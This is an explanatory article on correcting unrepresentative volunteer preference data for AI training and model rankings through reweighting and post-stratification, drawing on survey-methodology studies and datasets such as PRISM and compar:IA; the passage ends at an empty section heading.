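# Reweighting and post-stratification of unrepresentative preference data

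## Volunteer preference data and the idea of a weight

Preference data are records of which of two or more AI answers a person judged better. Developers train language models on these records, and researchers use them to rank models. The raters who make these judgements are often volunteers, who seldom resemble the population whose preferences a developer wants to learn. For example, if a site attracts mostly young programmers, its data will mostly reflect their preferences.

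Pollsters have the same problem with people who choose whether to answer a survey. They usually correct for it by reweighting, which means counting some respondents' answers more and others' less so that the sample matches the population on characteristics such as age and education. In post-stratification, the simplest form of reweighting, an analyst sorts the raters into groups and gives each group influence proportional to its share of the population.

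### From a vote to a trained model

The basic unit of preference data is the comparison, in which one rater judges between two answers to the same prompt (the text that a user types in). The French government runs a public website, compar:IA, where anyone can make one. According to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the site's data, a visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models side by side, continues the conversation if they wish, and then picks a winner or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By 7 February 2026 visitors had cast more than 250,000 votes, according to *compar:IA* (2026), the paper that introduced the service. Voting is optional, and the data release behind *What Wins a Vote?* holds 641,277 conversation turns but only about 208,000 reactions, so visitors gave no judgement on roughly two turns in three. Other projects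 ask raters to rank several answers or to score each one, and researchers then convert the rankings or scores into pairwise comparisons.

A common way to train on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. The developer first fits a reward model, a model that gives every answer a numerical score. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain, developers widely use the Bradley–Terry model for this step. It makes the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

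$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting the scores until these predicted chances match the recorded votes as closely as possible. In the second stage, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

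Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. They started from the fact that the second stage has an exact solution, and that in this solution the score of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ equals

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives that answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A comparison involves only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. The developer can then put the expression straight into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model on the votes themselves. This is direct preference optimization, or DPO.

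Under both methods, the votes usually enter the calculation as an unweighted sum, with one term per comparison. Suppose many raters compare the same two answers and a share $p$ of them picks A. A model flexible enough to fit the votes exactly will put the gap between the two scores at $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This gap depends on the raters only through $p$, so a crowd with a different $p$ would have given the model a different target. The fitted scores also depend on who votes when there are more than two answers. Halpern and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the scores rank answers by how often people prefer each one to a randomly drawn rival. In that result, the people are drawn at random from the target population, but a developer's votes come from whoever took part.

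### Who turns up, and whether it matters

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, point out that rater pools are often convenience samples, made up of the people who were easiest to reach. More than 13,500 people contributed to OpenAssistant, an early volunteer-built dataset. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of contributors conducted through the project's Discord chat server. Only 270 people answered, of whom 89.1% identified as male, and their median age was 26. The team warned that active contributors were more likely to respond and that a small number of heavy users had supplied much of the data.

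An unrepresentative pool of raters matters only if the groups in it would rate answers differently, and there is fairly good evidence that they often would. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI answers to prompts about gender. They then used DPO to train separate models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups, and repeated this on seven model architectures. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. These shifts are modest, and another AI model did the scoring (it agreed with human experts 85% of the time). But the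 design isolates the effect of who supplied the feedback, because little else differed between the paired models.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova (2026) identified age as the main demographic source of disagreement about which models are better. Some models' ranks shifted substantially between age groups. Ali and colleagues found that raters aged 51 to 60 judged answers less helpful than younger raters did, but found no consistent age effect on ratings of toxicity or emotional awareness.

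In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues tried to measure how a skewed pool of raters affects the people outside it, using ratings of 21 models that they collected from 1,500 people in late 2023. They drew random groups of 100 US participants, let each group choose the model it rated highest on average, and checked how a representative US sample had rated that model. All-male groups chose models that the sample as a whole rated lower than the choices of mixed groups. All-white groups chose models that the sample as a whole rated higher than the choices of mixed groups, but that its non-white members rated lower. A good average can therefore hide a loss to a minority, and weighting does not remove that problem because it aims at an average.

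### Population, sample, stratum, weight

The target population is the set of people whose preferences the developer wants the data to represent, such as all adults in a country or all users of a product. The sample is the people who supplied judgements. A stratum (plural strata) is a group of people who share certain recorded characteristics, such as women over 55 with a degree.

A weight is the number by which an analyst multiplies a rater's judgements so that the sample matches the population. Write $y_i = 1$ if rater $i$ prefers answer A and $y_i = 0$ if not, and let $w_i$ be that rater's weight. The weighted share for A is then

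$$\bar{y}_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With equal weights, this is the ordinary share of votes. Only the ratios between weights matter, so doubling every weight changes nothing. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in their paper on Meta's weighting package *balance*, scale each weight to equal the number of people in the population its respondent represents. They also note that the weights depend on who took part and not on how anyone voted, so an analyst can compute them once and use them for every question in the dataset.

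The methods come from survey research. When a statistical office samples people at random with known chances of selection, it can weight each person by one divided by their chance. Non-response complicates this because the office does not know how likely each person was to reply. Opt-in panels, which are lists of people who have agreed to take surveys, complicate it further because how people came to join is usually unknown too. *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples* (Wu, 2022) describes how falling response rates and rising costs have pushed survey research towards such sources. The classic warning about unrepresentative samples dates from 1936, when the *Literary Digest* magazine received about 2.4 million replies to its election poll and predicted a decisive defeat for Franklin Roosevelt, who won in a landslide.

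### A thousand volunteers

In an invented sample, 1,000 volunteers each compare the same two answers, A and B, once. The site records each volunteer's age group and whether they hold a degree.

| | With a degree | Without a degree | All | Share of sample | Share of population | Prefer A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 35 | 500 | 300 | 800 | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| 35 or over | 150 | 50 | 200 | 20% | 60% | 40% |

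Age alone is enough for a first correction. Among the younger volunteers 560 prefer A, and among the older ones 80 do. That makes 640 votes out of 1,000, a raw figure of 64%. But people under 35 make up four fifths of the sample and only two fifths of the population. Averaging the two groups by their population shares gives

$$0.40 \times 70\% + 0.60 \times 40\% = 28\% + 24\% = 52\%$$

Weighting gives the same result. Each volunteer's weight is their group's population share divided by its sample share, so each younger volunteer counts as half a vote and each older volunteer as three votes. The younger group then has 400 votes, 280 of them for A, and the older group has 600, 240 of them for A. In total, A receives 520 of the 1,000 votes.

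Weighting has turned a comfortable win for A into a near tie, although no volunteer has changed their mind. A bigger sample from the same source would not have helped. Going from 1,000 volunteers to 100,000 would shrink the chance variation in the raw figure from about 3 percentage points either way to about 0.3, but the figure would still vary around 64%.

The difference grows once a developer trains on the votes. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 64% share corresponds to a gap of 0.58 between the two scores, and a 52% share to a gap of 0.08. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, and the penalty strength $\beta$ is 0.2. The exact solution of the second stage multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. On the raw votes that factor is about 18, and the trained model gives A 95% of the time. On the corrected votes the factor is about 1.5, and the model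 gives A 60% of the time. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that errors that look minor in the scores can become large in the finished model.

### What the correction assumes

One number in the calculation, the 40% of the population under 35, had to come from outside the sample because, as Wu stresses, a volunteer sample contains no information that an analyst could use to correct its bias. The outside figure may come from a census or from a reference sample, which is a survey of the target population that is of known quality and records the same characteristics as the volunteer data. The reference survey doesn't need to include questions about AI answers.

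Even with the right population figure, 52% is correct only under two conditions.

The first condition is ignorable participation, which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, taking part is unrelated to preference. Wu writes it as $R_i \perp y_i \mid x_i$, where $R_i$ marks whether person $i$ took part, $y_i$ is their preference and $x_i$ their recorded characteristics. In the example, 200 older volunteers stand in for everyone aged 35 or over, and 40% of them prefer A, so 40% of the older people who never visited the site must prefer A too. The volunteers may be keener on technology than their neighbours, as long as keen and indifferent people of the same age group choose A equally often. That could well be true for two recipes and false for two answers about whether AI will take people's jobs, so the condition has to be justified separately for each kind of question.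 It cannot be checked from the votes, because they include nobody who stayed away.

The second condition is overlap, which statisticians also call positivity. Every kind of person in the population must have some chance of taking part. A website gives no chance to people who never go online, so if the target population includes them, the condition fails even though all four strata of the invented sample contain volunteers, the smallest with only 50. Sarig and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to learn about North America but surveys only people in the United States. However much the researcher knows about the respondents, no set of weights is likely to make them represent Canada.

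## Choosing the population and the quantity to estimate

In the invented sample of 1,000 volunteers, the corrected figure of 52% for answer A applies to a population in which 40% of people are under 35. If the developer instead wants to represent the users of its product, and 70% of them are under 35, the same votes give 0.70 × 70% + 0.30 × 40% = 61%. If it wants to represent everyone the product affects, and only a quarter of those people are under 35, the figure is 47.5% and B wins. The developer can't tell from the votes which figure to use, so it has to choose a population before computing any weights.

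### Adults, users or everyone affected

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI acknowledged that it had aligned its models to the preferences of a set of paid labellers, and that the instructions they received and doing the work as a job had influenced those preferences. The customers who build products on the models, those products' end users and the wider public also had a stake, and these groups' interests can conflict. For example, a customer may want people to spend as much time as possible on its platform, which isn't necessarily what those people want.

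A country's adults are the easiest population to work with, because a census records their number, age and sex. Counting each adult once, as in an election, also suits a public service such as compar:IA. But this population includes many people who will never use the product and excludes users who are under 18 or live abroad.

One reason to choose a product's users as the target population is that they have to live with its answers. A developer can count its accounts, but if it knows little about the people behind them, it needs to survey users to estimate the population shares. Users are also a self-selected group. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a company whose chatbot helps school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid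 for low-income students, so training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This feedback needs no correction if the target population is the company's customers, but if it is all applicants, low-income students need more weight. Targeting current users can also keep a group underrepresented, because people whom a product serves badly tend to leave.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that a developer would ideally consider the preferences of everyone whom an AI system will affect. Where that is infeasible, they argue, it should look for a smaller group whose feedback would lead to roughly the same result. They add that some of those affected, such as small children, might need other people to represent them. Everyone affected is probably the most defensible target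 population in principle, but it is the hardest to use. If a company drafts its rejection letters with a chatbot, the chatbot affects job applicants who have never used it, and no census counts them. An analyst will usually have to use a country's adults as an approximation. Recomputing the weights for a second population takes little work, so it makes sense to report results for more than one.

### Counting people and not clicks

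Population shares are based on the number of people in each group, but people can contribute different numbers of comparisons to a preference dataset. If 100 volunteers make two comparisons each and one enthusiast makes 200, the enthusiast supplies half the data. Post-stratification alone does not fix this, because it gives every comparison within a stratum the same weight, so the enthusiast still counts a hundred times as much as a volunteer in the same stratum. This problem occurs in practice, as with OpenAssistant's heavy users.

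The remedy is to divide each rater's comparisons by their number. Let $N_i$ be the number of comparisons that rater $i$ made, and let $y_{ij} = 1$ if the rater chose A in comparison $j$ and 0 if not. The weighted share for A becomes

$$\bar{y}_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i \left( \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{j=1}^{N_i} y_{ij} \right)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The part in brackets is the rater's average, so each person contributes one number and the weight applies to the person. A developer training on the votes can do the same by multiplying each comparison's term by $w_i / N_i$.

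Preference-learning theory typically assumes that every rater counts equally. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) models each query as answered by a rater drawn independently and uniformly at random. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, define the pooled preference as a plain average over $n$ raters, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i P_i$, where $P_i$ is the probability that rater $i$ prefers the first answer. Averaging scores instead of probabilities can give a different result. On a site where people vote as often as they like, an unweighted fit estimates $\sum_i N_i P_i / \sum_i N_i$, where $N_i$ is the number of votes rater $i$ casts. Weighting each vote by $1/N_i$ restores the plain average.

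The division makes the estimate less precise, because a rater who made two hundred judgements now counts the same as one who made a single careless click, even though the two hundred judgements reveal much more about that rater's taste. It also requires an identifier that links each rater's comparisons, which some datasets lack. And it would be the wrong step for a developer who wants to satisfy the average request rather than the average person. In that case, users should be weighted in proportion to how much they use the product, which may have little to do with how often they vote.

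### When raters choose their own prompts

On many sites, raters also write their own prompts, so groups can differ in their topics as well as their tastes. When they differ in topics, weighting the raters also changes the mix of prompts.

Suppose raters compare two models, X and Y, on their own prompts. People under 35 ask about coding in 60% of their prompts, and older people in 20%. Both age groups prefer X on 70% of coding prompts and 40% of other prompts. If 80% of the volunteers are under 35 and everyone makes the same number of comparisons, coding accounts for 52% of the prompts and X wins 55.6% of the votes. Weighting the under-35s down to 40% reduces coding to 36% of the prompts and X's share of the votes to 50.8%, entirely because the mix of topics changes.

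Whether this is an improvement depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. Let $S_g$ be group $g$'s share of the population, $q_{t \mid g}$ the share of its prompts that fall on topic $t$, and $m_{gt}$ the share of its votes for X on that topic. Weighting by person estimates

$$\sum_g S_g \sum_t q_{t \mid g}\, m_{gt}$$

which measures how well X would do if the whole population came to the site and typed its own prompts. An analyst who wants the population's verdict on a fixed list of prompts should choose the topic shares $Q_t$ separately and estimate

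$$\sum_t Q_t \sum_g S_g\, m_{gt}$$

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) builds this separation into its notation. It uses one set of weights for people, one distribution for training queries, and another for the queries the finished system will face.

The topic mix also affects whose preferences a reward model learns on each topic. In the example, younger people supply 0.40 × 0.60 = 24% of the total weight through coding prompts, and older people supply 0.60 × 0.20 = 12%. Even after weighting, younger people therefore supply two thirds of the weight on coding prompts, though they are two fifths of the population. That seems reasonable for coding, because the people who ask the questions also use the answers. It is harder to defend for immigration, because an answer can affect people who would never ask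 the question. For immigration prompts, the analyst should make the weights within the topic match the population.

### What PRISM found

The PRISM dataset gives some idea of how large these effects are. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 participants through Prolific, a site for finding research participants, and paid them £9 an hour. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and values, and was then asked to hold six conversations with AI models: two on anything they liked, two on something that mattered to their values and two on a controversial subject. Participants wrote their own opening prompts. Up to four models replied, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations.

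For the United States and the United Kingdom, the PRISM team sought samples that matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, it aimed for a spread of regions and balanced each country's sample by gender where it could. The combined dataset therefore does not represent any single population. Nearly half of its participants came from the US and UK studies, and all participants had to be fluent in English.

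Kirk and colleagues had to adjust even the two national samples. They found that the US sample contained too many white and middle-aged people, and they redrew both samples to match census proportions more closely. This left 243 people in the UK and 230 in the US, with remaining gaps of up to about 7 percentage points. They could draw only from people they had already recruited, and they warned that matching recorded characteristics more closely had meant a smaller sample.

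Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics by similarity of meaning, leaving out the 30% that fitted none. They then tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted a person's topics, after allowing for the type of conversation. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel. Americans asked about abortion more than participants from any other region did. About 11% of the estimated effects were statistically significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. So topics vary with who is asking, but the groups overlap a great deal. Among small clusters of near-identical prompts, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw would be. Disagreement also persisted when the prompt stayed the same, for example among the seven religious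 and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists.

The team then ranked the 21 models by their head-to-head results, using only data from 1,246 people who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation. This restriction controls for part of the topic problem, but participants still had unequal influence because some contributed three conversations and others six. Judging from the totals, 269 people contributed three, so each of them had about half the influence of someone who contributed six.

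Rankings depended on both the topic and the sample. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the opposite. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among African participants. The regional results call for caution because the African participants came from a single study of 88 people in South Africa. The team found that even random samples of 100 people were noisy enough to spread support fairly evenly over the top ten models.

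Kirk and colleagues also applied their method to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, and open models such as Zephyr did significantly better. Weighting Chatbot Arena's visitors to match PRISM's participants would probably not remove these differences, because Chatbot Arena's prompts lean towards coding and other tasks, while PRISM steered people towards values and controversial topics.

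People in a representative sample still disagree about which model they prefer. In the US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three randomly chosen rivals.

### Weights change the voters, not the voting rule

Any method that turns conflicting preferences into one ranking is in effect a voting rule. The choice of rule can decide the winner, and reweighting the voters cannot show which rule is right. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters each rank three options, and three well-known rules produce three different winners from the same ballots.

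Fitting a Bradley–Terry model also applies a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ranking answers by their fitted scores, and so by how often people prefer each one to a random rival, amounts to the Borda count, a rule under which a voter who ranks three answers gives two points to the first, one to the second and none to the last. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, give a short proof. At the best fit, the wins that the model predicts for each answer, added up over its rivals, must equal its actual wins:

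$$\sum_{j \neq i} P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Raising $r_i$ raises every term on the right, so an answer with more total wins must have a higher score. Weighting replaces the raters' win rates on the left with estimates for the population, but the equation stays the same.

Suppose one group ranks three answers A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A. The first group makes up 80% of the raters but only 60% of the population.

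| Answer | Points from first group | Points from second group | Borda score at 80/20 | Borda score at 60/40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A wins on the raw data, but B wins when the data are weighted to the correct population shares, even though 60% of the population prefers A to B. The fitted model scores B about 0.31 points above A, so it predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. A perfect census of the population would have given the same scores, so the weights did not cause the error. In this example, more than two thirds of the population must prefer A for it to win under the Borda count, compared with more than half under a simple majority vote.

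An argument for B is that nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of people rank A last. But B wins only when C is included, and nobody ranks C first. Without C, the fit would favour A by 60 to 40. This dependence is awkward because the rival answers are often whatever a model happened to generate.

The Borda result also assumes conditions that real data may not meet: unlimited votes, a model that can give any answer any score, and equal numbers of comparisons for every pair. In the example, A would win at the correct shares if raters saw A against B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that the fit does follow pairwise majorities if a single person judges each pair. An analyst therefore needs to know how a site chose its pairs as well as who voted on them.

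Weighting also cannot show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In the Pell Grant example, information about the grant is a slight nuisance to richer students and very valuable to poorer ones. Even with each group weighted to its correct share, richer students could outvote poorer ones, because a comparison records only which answer a person preferred. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

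### Population-proportional alignment

Kim and colleagues propose population-proportional alignment, under which the model should give each answer with a probability that roughly matches the share of people who like it best. They object that standard training, if it leaves out the penalty for drifting from the original model, produces a model that always gives the winning answer, even if that answer won by 51 to 49.

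Their method infers these shares from the comparisons and needs no demographic data. Anyone whose favourite is answer $i$ will choose it over every rival. The share of people with that favourite therefore cannot exceed the answer's worst head-to-head result:

$$u_i = \min_{j \neq i} P(i \text{ beats } j)$$

The model then gives answer $i$ with probability $u_i / \sum_j u_j$. Developers who care more about majorities can use an optional setting that shifts probability towards the answers with the highest $u_i$.

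These bounds are the best we can get in general, because comparisons do not determine the shares. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with two populations. In the first, a third of people rank the answers A > B > C, a third B > A > C, and a third C > A > B. In the second, two thirds rank them A > B > C and one third C > B > A. Both populations produce the same win rate for every pair, but B is the favourite of a third of people in the first and of nobody in the second.

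The team tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard training chose a film that people preferred to a random one 78% of the time, but gave no probability to other people's favourites. With the proportional rule, that figure fell to 60%, but every film got at least 49% of its proportional share. Tests on a language model were less decisive. GPT-4.1 simulated two groups of raters in an 80:20 ratio, and the rule scored clearly higher than DPO on proportionality when the groups differed in style (0.50 against 0.38), but only slightly higher when they differed in expertise (0.14 against 0.13).

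The method assumes that every rater has a complete ranking without ties. It also assumes that the comparisons come from the population of interest, which matters more for volunteer data because the method infers the shares of whoever did the rating. In the example with answers A, B and C, the raw votes give $u$ values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so the model would give A 80% of the time and B 20%. These percentages match the make-up of the volunteers exactly, but the correct ones are 60% and 40%. To get those, the analyst has to weight the comparisons before applying the rule.

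## Choosing the characteristics to weight on

Weighting the invented sample on age moved answer A from 64% to 52%. The site could have asked its volunteers about dozens of other things, and most of them would have moved the result much less. For a characteristic that divides people into two groups, the size of the correction is a simple product. Let $s$ be one group's share of the sample and $S$ its share of the population, and let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the shares who prefer A in that group and in the other. Then

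$$\text{raw figure} - \text{weighted figure} = (s - S)(m_1 - m_2)$$

For age, the correction is (0.80 − 0.40) × (70% − 40%), or 12 points. The gap in shares, $s - S$, shows how strongly the characteristic is related to taking part, and the gap in votes, $m_1 - m_2$, how strongly it is related to the preference. If either gap is zero, the correction is zero, so weighting on a characteristic can remove bias only if it is related to both taking part and the preference.

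### Four combinations

Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, worked out how weighting affects variance (the chance variation in an estimate) as well as bias. They simulated surveys in which some people didn't respond, and weighted the respondents on a characteristic with ten categories. The last two columns of the table below give the typical error, which combines bias and chance variation, for samples of 2,000 people of whom 52% responded. The true average was about 26.4.

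| Link to taking part | Link to the outcome | Bias | Variance | Error, unweighted | Error, weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Strong | Falls | Tends to fall | 7.02 | 0.42 |
| Weak | Strong | Little change | Falls | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Strong | None | No change | Rises | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Weak | None | No change | Little change | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The improvement in the top row is so large because, in the simulation, participation was ignorable within each category. This may not hold for real volunteers.

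Variance can fall because weighting to fixed population shares removes the chance variation in a sample's make-up. It rises in the third row because some people's answers count for much more than others'. For example, if a site recruits heavily through one newsletter, subscribers are much more likely to take part. But if they vote like everyone else, weighting on subscription adds noise without reducing bias.

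When volunteer data are very skewed, weighting can increase variance even if the characteristic is a good one to weight on. In the invented sample, weighting on age widens the margin of error from about 3 points to about 4, because 200 older volunteers must represent 60% of the population. This small increase is worth accepting because the weighting removes 12 points of bias.

Little and Vartivarian concluded that a weighting variable should above all predict the outcome, and that predicting who responds is useful but secondary. This criterion is convenient for preference data because an analyst can check the votes to see whether two groups choose differently. A characteristic may matter for some prompts and not others, so a single set of weights may reduce bias on some prompts and only add noise on the rest.

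### Pew's test of variables and methods

*For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) describes how the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, tested how much the choice of characteristics matters. In the summer of 2016, three companies each gave the same questionnaire to more than 10,000 members of online opt-in panels. For 24 of the questions, such as whether people had voted in 2014 or owned their home, high-quality surveys, mostly federal ones, had already provided benchmark answers. The researchers measured bias as the average gap between the panels' answers and these benchmarks.

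They compared two sets of weighting variables. The basic set was age, sex, education, race and ethnicity, and region. The expanded set added party, ideology, voter registration and whether the person was an evangelical Christian. They also compared three statistical methods: raking, matching and propensity weighting. Raking adjusts the weights to one characteristic after another until all the totals fit. Matching keeps the volunteers who most resemble the members of a representative sample and discards the rest. Propensity weighting is a form of inverse-probability weighting. The three methods and four combinations of them made seven procedures, which they ran 1,000 times on random subsamples of between 2,000 and 8,000 people.

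The unweighted bias averaged 8.4 percentage points. The three basic methods reduced it to the following levels:

| Method | Demographics, 2,000 people | Demographics, 8,000 people | Demographics and politics, 2,000 people | Demographics and politics, 8,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raking | 7.7 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Matching | 7.9 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Propensity weighting | 7.7 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

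No procedure reduced the average bias below 6 points, so even the best one left about 70% of the bias in place. Averaged over the methods, weighting on political variables as well as demographics removed 1.4 points more bias than weighting on demographics alone. The complex methods never improved on raking by more than 0.3 points.

Larger samples hardly improved accuracy. The best procedure with 8,000 people was only 0.2 points more accurate than the best with 2,000. When raking used both sets of variables, the margin of error shrank from 1.8 points to 0.5 as the sample grew, but the bias stayed at 6.3.

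The averages hide large differences between topics. On political engagement, the unweighted bias was 22.3 points. Weighting on demographics alone removed 2.9 points, and weighting on demographics and political variables together removed 11.7. That fits the rule, since the panels overrepresented registered voters by 19 points and registration is closely related to voting. The weighted samples still overstated 2014 turnout by 17 points, though some of that may come from people who said they had voted when they hadn't.

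Weighting made the estimates of personal finances worse. The panels contained too many people with postgraduate degrees, but also too many poor people. The share whose household had received food stamps (government help with buying food) was 13 points too high. Giving graduates less weight corrected the education figures but made the sample even poorer. Little and Vartivarian had warned that weighting can increase bias, and a site that compares AI answers could have the same problem. If its few older volunteers are mostly retired engineers, giving older people more weight also gives engineers more weight.

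Weighting on the expanded variables also changed some opinion estimates but not others. Support for the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, fell from 51% to 46%, while the share who thought the economic system unfairly favours powerful interests stayed at 72%.

### Gelman's reply

The statistician Andrew Gelman agreed that the variables matter most, but objected to Pew's conclusion that complex methods add little. In *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis is not what you do…* (2018), a post on his blog, he argued that complex methods are valuable because they let an analyst adjust for more variables. Raking on each characteristic separately may miss combinations that matter, such as young people without degrees, but raking on many combinations produces very noisy weights. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP), which Pew hadn't tested, reduces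 this problem by using data from similar groups to help estimate small ones.

Mercer replied in the same post that MRP needs a separate model for each question, which is impractical for a survey with about 90 questions. He also thought that many researchers had drawn the wrong lesson from an election study that applied MRP to a very unrepresentative sample of Xbox users. In his view, the method worked there because the researchers had powerful variables, such as party, and knew their distribution in the population. Gelman accepted this, and the two agreed that a fancy method can't work without such data.

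For preference data, how much the choice of method matters depends on how many useful characteristics have known population figures. If the analyst has only age, sex and education, Pew's results suggest that the choice will make little difference. A method that can handle more variables becomes worthwhile when more are available.

### Newer benchmark studies

Later work mostly supports Pew's pessimism about opt-in samples. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023) compared three opt-in samples with three panels recruited by random sampling, 29,937 adults in all. Pew weighted all six samples the same way, using variables that included volunteering and voter registration. Across 28 benchmarks, the average error was 5.8 points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the randomly recruited panels.

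Much of the opt-in error seems to have come from people who made little effort to answer truthfully. About 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the random panels. Weighting on personal characteristics does not correct such answers, and it could increase the error if careless respondents belong to a group that receives a large weight. A site that collects votes on AI answers needs to check separately for careless clicking.

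The gap between the two kinds of panel may be smaller elsewhere. Vehovar and Čehovin (2026), in *Evaluating probability and nonprobability online panels*, compared 1,034 survey items in Slovenia and expressed each error as a percentage of the benchmark. The median error was 16% for an opt-in panel and 14% for a randomly recruited one. They repeated the calculation on Pew's data and got 29% and 12%, respectively.

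The most encouraging result comes from *A Demonstration of Propensity-Score Weighting to Adjust a Social Media Nonprobability Sample* (Pollard, Robbins and Griswold, 2026), which compared 822 Twitter users with a random sample of 1,972 Americans. The Twitter users were younger, better educated and more liberal. Weighting on demographics, political ideology and measures of personality and technology use reconciled the two samples on 25 of 27 political attitudes. This result is much better than Pew's, but ideology is closely related to political attitudes, and a weighted sample of 822 people is noisy enough to hide moderate differences.

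### How well demographics predict judgements of text

How much demographic weighting helps with AI preferences depends partly on how well demographics predict what people choose. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Beyond Demographics*, using five datasets containing 147,648 judgements by 2,614 American raters. The raters scored texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness or sentiment, or judged the safety of conversations with AI systems.

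Orlikowski and colleagues trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict individual ratings. One version was given only the text, and others were also given either the rater's age, gender, race and education or an identity number for the rater. On new texts rated by people in the training data, demographics improved predictions a little and identity numbers improved them much more. For raters who weren't in the training data, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. The earlier gain had come mainly from raters with a unique combination of characteristics, so the model had been using demographics to identify individuals. They also cite a 2024 finding by Hu and Collier that raters' characteristics explain less than 10% of the variation in several similar datasets.

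Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*. They had three language models label texts for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness, then checked which human raters the models agreed with. The estimated probability of agreement ranged only from 0.46 to 0.55 across demographic groups, and the amount of disagreement among the human raters predicted agreement with the models far better than demographics did. This is weaker evidence about people's preferences, because two groups can agree with a model equally often and still disagree with each other.

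Demographic weighting can still be useful despite the findings of these studies, because a characteristic that barely helps predict one person's vote can make a large difference to an average if the sample is skewed enough. In the invented sample, age explains only about 6% of the variation in votes, and the rest is among people in the same age group. Yet weighting on age moves the result by 12 points.

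The size of the correction for real AI preferences is less certain. None of these datasets consists of comparisons between AI answers, and a 30-point gap between age groups is probably an overestimate. With a 5-point gap, the same skew in age would move the result by only 2 points. Because demographics explain little of the variation in preferences, people in the same stratum also differ widely, and volunteers may differ a lot from the rest of their stratum in ways that no demographic record shows.

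### Characteristics beyond demographics

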